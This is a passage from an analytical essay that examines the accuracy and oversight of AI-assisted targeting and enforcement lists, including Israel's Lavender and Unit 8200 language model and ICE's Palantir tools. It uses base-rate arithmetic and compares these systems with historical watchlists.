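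Taken at face value, a 10% error rate on 37,000 names means that 3,700 of the people listed were not militants. That count excludes bystanders, and two of the officers said the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

Lavender's reported precision is far higher than anything SKYNET could have achieved, mostly because the base rate was higher. Israeli intelligence later counted 47,653 militants in Gaza, or one resident in 48, whereas 200 couriers would be one phone in 275,000. The higher precision doesn't mean that Lavender was a better classifier. Wrongly marking 3,700 of Gaza's roughly 2.25 million non-militants is a false alarm rate of 0.16%, about the same as SKYNET's with its seven original examples.

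The 90% figure would also stop applying if the army changed the cut-off, and B. said it did. On days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower ratings because commanders kept demanding more. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program began to select police officers and civil defence staff. A quota combined with a falling threshold had also filled lists in earlier programs, but here an officer could add thousands of names by changing one number.

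The Israeli military disputes nearly all of this. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024; last updated October 2026) describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing existing intelligence. According to the IDF, an analyst must independently establish that a person is a lawful target, another officer must approve the finding, and a commander decides whether to strike. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

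Both accounts of the human check could be accurate, since one describes the written procedure and the other what officers did in the first weeks of a war. The denial that any system makes predictions is harder to accept. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science centre gave a lecture on a system that rated Palestinians by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people made the final decisions. He may have been describing a system other than Lavender.

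The 90% figure and the 20-second check come from anonymous testimony, but some of the witnesses supported the system. B. thought that it had "proven itself", and another officer defended accepting its errors to save time. Such witnesses had little reason to invent weaknesses.

According to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, which drew on a later leak, Israeli military intelligence had by May 2025 recorded about 8,900 of its 47,653 named militants as dead or probably dead. The death toll in Gaza was then some 53,000. Late in 2024 the army's Southern Command had put the number of dead militants at around 17,000, without a list of names. An intelligence source said that people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". Phoenix officers likewise had to decide after a man's death who he had been. The army did not dispute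 the figures when the magazine first asked about them, but called them incorrect three weeks later.

The database can't be used to calculate Lavender's error rate, because most of the dead may never have been on any list. The database also leaves out militants the army could not identify by name.

### Language models and intercepted calls

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the Israeli army set up a team to find military uses for the technology. The available models handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects, so Unit 8200 began building its own. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, published in March 2025, reports that the unit trained the model on about 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted conversations. The unit was still training it in the second half of 2024, and it was unclear whether anyone had used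 it. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* (2025) records that in September 2025, after further reporting, Microsoft cut off the unit's access to technology it had used to store intercepted calls.

Unlike Lavender, this language model learns how people talk from millions of ordinary calls, without anyone having to label the speakers as members or non-members. Selection happens later, when an officer asks the model about a person or a village. The results therefore depend less on the accuracy of old membership records and more on which questions the officer asks.

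Officers were already using smaller models in the West Bank to find Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or whose words suggested "troublemaking", and to predict who might throw stones during a raid. Nobody has published an error rate for these models, and one would be hard to define because many angry people never attack anyone.

The intelligence sources worried more about the number of arrests than about accuracy. They described a growing list of suspects in every locality, from which commanders could choose. One said that a division commander might simply want "100 arrests per month in his area". A vague suspicion was often enough for administrative detention, which lasts six months, can be renewed and involves no trial. The army replied only that professionals oversee its tools through a rigorous process.

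A list of everyone a model has ever flagged will eventually include a large part of the population, even if nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose that the model wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 10,000, and that the army records 1,000 conversations a year for each person. After one year the model will have flagged about 10% of innocent people at least once, and after five years about 39%.

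### Immigration enforcement in the United States

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, receives tips from the public. Since May 2025, a language model supplied by Palantir has briefly summarized each web tip and suggested a category for it, according to *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory. The model had no additional training on agency data. It doesn't decide whether a tip is true, but it affects which tips analysts read first.

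The summary is in English whatever language the tip was in, and an analyst has to click a button to see a full translation. The summary may well omit details that would help an analyst spot a grudge, such as a complaint about unpaid rent, or repeated phrases that would show that one person sent three tips. DHS has published no test of what the summaries leave out.

A second Palantir tool, ELITE, helps officers find people. In January 2026 404 Media's *ELITE* reported that it puts potential deportation targets on a map, opens a dossier on each one and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. It draws on data from the health department, among other sources. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* describes a narrower tool, a language model that extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants for officers to review. Both descriptions may be correct if the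 inventory covers only the part of ELITE that uses AI.

A White House memorandum requires agencies to follow extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) explains that AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. DHS presumed ELITE to be high-impact but then decided that it was not, because it outputs only addresses and officers check them. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) found no public information on ELITE's accuracy and little on how officers review its results.

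The same inventory lists a "Hurricane Score", which predicts whether a person ICE monitors outside detention will fail to comply with check-ins. Officers may consider the score when deciding how closely to monitor someone. Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, counted 238 AI uses in the inventory and found the fields on risk management more than 80% empty. GAO reviewed the inventory in February 2026 and concluded that it contained the required information, which evidently doesn't have to include error rates. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the entries give little detail on how well enforcement tools perform.

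The closest thing to an official accuracy test concerns a simpler program. In June 2025 ICE asked the tax agency, the IRS, for the addresses of 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied 47,289. According to Thomson Reuters' *IRS-ICE Data Sharing Error Admission Sparks Congressional, Legal Backlash*, the IRS later determined that nearly 5% of these disclosures relied on information from ICE that might be incomplete or insufficient. The IRS's software was supposed to confirm that ICE had given an address for each person, but it checked only that the field wasn't blank, so it accepted entries such as "Unknown Address".

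TaxProf Blog's *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons to ICE* (2026) quotes the Treasury inspector general's audit of the exchange, which found that the matching criteria could not identify records "accurately and consistently". A federal judge had ruled in February 2026 that the IRS broke the law approximately 42,695 times, FedScoop reported. That figure counts unlawful disclosures and doesn't measure how many addresses were wrong.

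Database searches can also produce a list of people very quickly without AI. In the spring of 2025 DHS ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through a national police database, got about 6,400 matches and terminated many of those students' immigration records. The mistake was to treat any police record as a reason to act, when some of the students had only a dismissed charge or a minor traffic matter. After dozens of lawsuits the government restored the records.

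People can also enter these systems because they watched an arrest. *ICE Is Reportedly Putting ICE Observers, Protesters in a Palantir Database* (McKay, 2026) describes a proposed class action in Maine that accuses agents of compiling dossiers on observers and storing them in ICE's case management system. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) reports that court records in the case show how such entries can reach border screening. There is no evidence that anyone has trained a classifier on these records. A classifier trained on them with "subject of an investigation" as the label would learn to associate filming an arrest with being a suspect.

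### Selecting places

Some systems select places instead of people. The Israeli army's Habsora, or "the Gospel", suggests buildings and other objects that may have a military use. Maven, the American software that investigators linked to the strike on the school in Minab, also handles sites. A place is usually easier to check than a person's secret allegiance, but the Minab strike shows that an army can still fail to check it.

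An error about a place affects everyone there. ELITE selects places as well as people, because its map shows where potential targets cluster. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues cite sworn testimony that officers use it to find "target rich" areas. Suppose that a neighbourhood of 10,000 people has 200 targets on the map, and that 70% of the addresses are right. Then 140 targets live there, and an officer who stopped residents at random would stop about 70 people for every target. Even if the neighbourhood had the most targets in the city, the map would be no reason to suspect any particular resident.

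Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", turned Lavender's output into a list of places by alerting the army when a marked man entered his family's home. A strike then depended on two judgements, that he was a militant and that he was in the house. If each was right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, both would be right 81% of the time. The officers described cases in which the army bombed a house when the man was not there.

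### Objections to the historical comparison

B. told +972 Magazine that he trusted a statistical method far more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. His preference was reasonable. Unlike an informer in a Vietnamese village, a classifier has no motive to seek revenge or a neighbour's land, and it gives the same rating to two people with identical records.

A classifier can learn from a person's grudge if it gets into the labels, and ICE's tip line takes accusations directly from the public. The people who prepared Lavender's training examples used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, apparently without any grudge against Gaza's civil defence workers. The result could be worse than one officer's prejudice, because a program applies the same mistake to everyone it scores.

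The use of sensor data is a stronger point in favour of the new systems. A jealous neighbour can lie about where a man goes at night, but can't easily change his phone's location history. Much of the trouble with Curveball and Guantánamo's informers arose because there was no such record to check their stories against. An agency that used phone data only to test accusations might well have a more accurate list.

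SKYNET and, by the officers' account, Lavender used phone data in another way, to choose suspects. Somebody has to decide which pattern indicates membership, and this can't be determined from phone records. One of Lavender's critics asked whether a man who helped Hamas without a salary, or who had left it years ago, was an operative. Phones also change hands, especially in a war. Captured documents are probably a better source of labels than phones or informers. The sources familiar with the Israeli database of 47,653 names said it was based on the militant groups' own documents, though journalists could not verify this.

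Defenders of these systems can also argue that software is easier to audit than a network of informers. An auditor can run a program again on the same data, or change one input and see how it affects the score, but can't do the same with an informer's conversation in a village. The random sample of Lavender's names, if it happened as described, was a better test than any known from Phoenix.

An audit of this kind can show whether a program is consistent and which inputs it relies on. To learn whether the people it names are militants, the auditor needs evidence that didn't come from the same files. SKYNET's slides compare the program with the NSA's own surveillance list, and GAO checked whether DHS had filled in its inventory. Neither check could have revealed that an agency was watching the wrong people. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank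 RUSI, found no indication that the army had a process for correcting Lavender once it was in use.

The historical programs also differ in their aims. Stalin was willing to kill large numbers of innocent people, and the Colombian soldiers knew their victims were civilians. Error rates from such programs don't predict the error rate of an agency that wants an accurate list. It would therefore be wrong to argue that AI lists must be as bad as the Soviet ones just because both are lists.

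It has much less force against the comparison with Phoenix or the American watchlist, whose managers tried to improve accuracy but still had to deal with quotas or old entries. An agency's aims can also change under pressure. According to the officers, the Israeli army began by testing Lavender and within weeks was lowering the cut-off when it ran short of targets. The IDF says its procedures forbid relying on such a tool alone, but it has published no figures on how often officers followed those procedures.

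AI systems can build lists faster than older programs could. The Phoenix program needed clerks to fill in worksheets, which limited how fast its file could grow. Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war*, written with the peace organisation PAX, contends that AI decision-support systems make meaningful human control impossible, but the arithmetic for Lavender doesn't support that. Reviewing 37,000 names for half an hour each would take 18,500 hours, or about 90 officers working 40 hours a week for five weeks. A large army could have done this if it had bombed more slowly.

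Governments also haven't agreed on how much checking is enough. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until there are rules, including a ban on unreliable data. A moratorium would prevent mistakes like those the officers described, but it wouldn't stop an army from returning to informers and card files, which were also unreliable.

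### Where AI could improve the old lists

In principle, AI could correct several faults common to the older programs by tracing each claim to its source, finding duplicates, flagging outdated entries and attaching a probability to each name. But no agency has published a test showing that AI made a real list of people more accurate. The IDF says its tools reduce errors but gives no numbers.

The best evidence on tracing claims to a source comes from record-keeping rather than AI. The Israeli database linked the name of every militant the army was sure it had killed to a specific piece of intelligence. That method produced a count of 8,900, including probable deaths, which was about half the earlier estimate of 17,000 that relied largely on commanders' word. The true number is probably somewhat higher than 8,900, since some dead fighters had no name in the files. Even so, requiring a name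 and a source evidently removed many invented kills. A language model could do some of this work by searching old files for the original report behind each accusation, provided it quoted the passage so an officer could check it.

The experiment by Metales and colleagues with linked news articles supports using software to find duplicates, but intelligence reports are shorter and more secret, and nobody has published the same test on them. The IRS case suggests starting with an easier task, such as recognising that "Failed to Provide" isn't an address. A language model should be able to do this, and DHS assigns a similar task to the model in ELITE. DHS could measure that model's accuracy by having staff read just a few hundred of the same documents, but no such result is public.

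There is no published evidence on using AI to remove outdated entries. A database can delete an entry on a fixed date without AI. It is harder to notice that the reason for an entry has disappeared, for instance because an agent closed the case in another system. A language model might do that well, since it can read thousands of case notes and flag the ones that seem to need a human decision. It might also produce weak reasons for keeping people on the list, depending on how the agency words its instructions. The IDF says it regularly updates and verifies Lavender's data, but it does not say how many names it has removed.

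Of the possible improvements, existing systems come closest to using probabilities, because some already produce scores. Lavender reportedly rated people from 1 to 100, and ELITE scores addresses. An agency can find out how reliable each score is by checking a random sample at each level against independent evidence. The results might look like this invented example of 37,000 names.

| Score | People | Members in the checked sample | Precision of a list that goes down to this score |
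|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 15,000 | 95% | 95% |
| 80–89 | 10,000 | 70% | 85% |
| 70–79 | 12,000 | 40% | 70% |

A single check of the whole list would show that 70% of the names were right, but not that most of the last 12,000 were wrong. With the separate samples, an officer who wanted to lower the cut-off from 80 to 70 would know beforehand that about 7,200 of the 12,000 extra people would not be members. Checking 200 names at each level would give each percentage to within about seven points. Neither Israel nor the United States has published such a table for any system that selects people.
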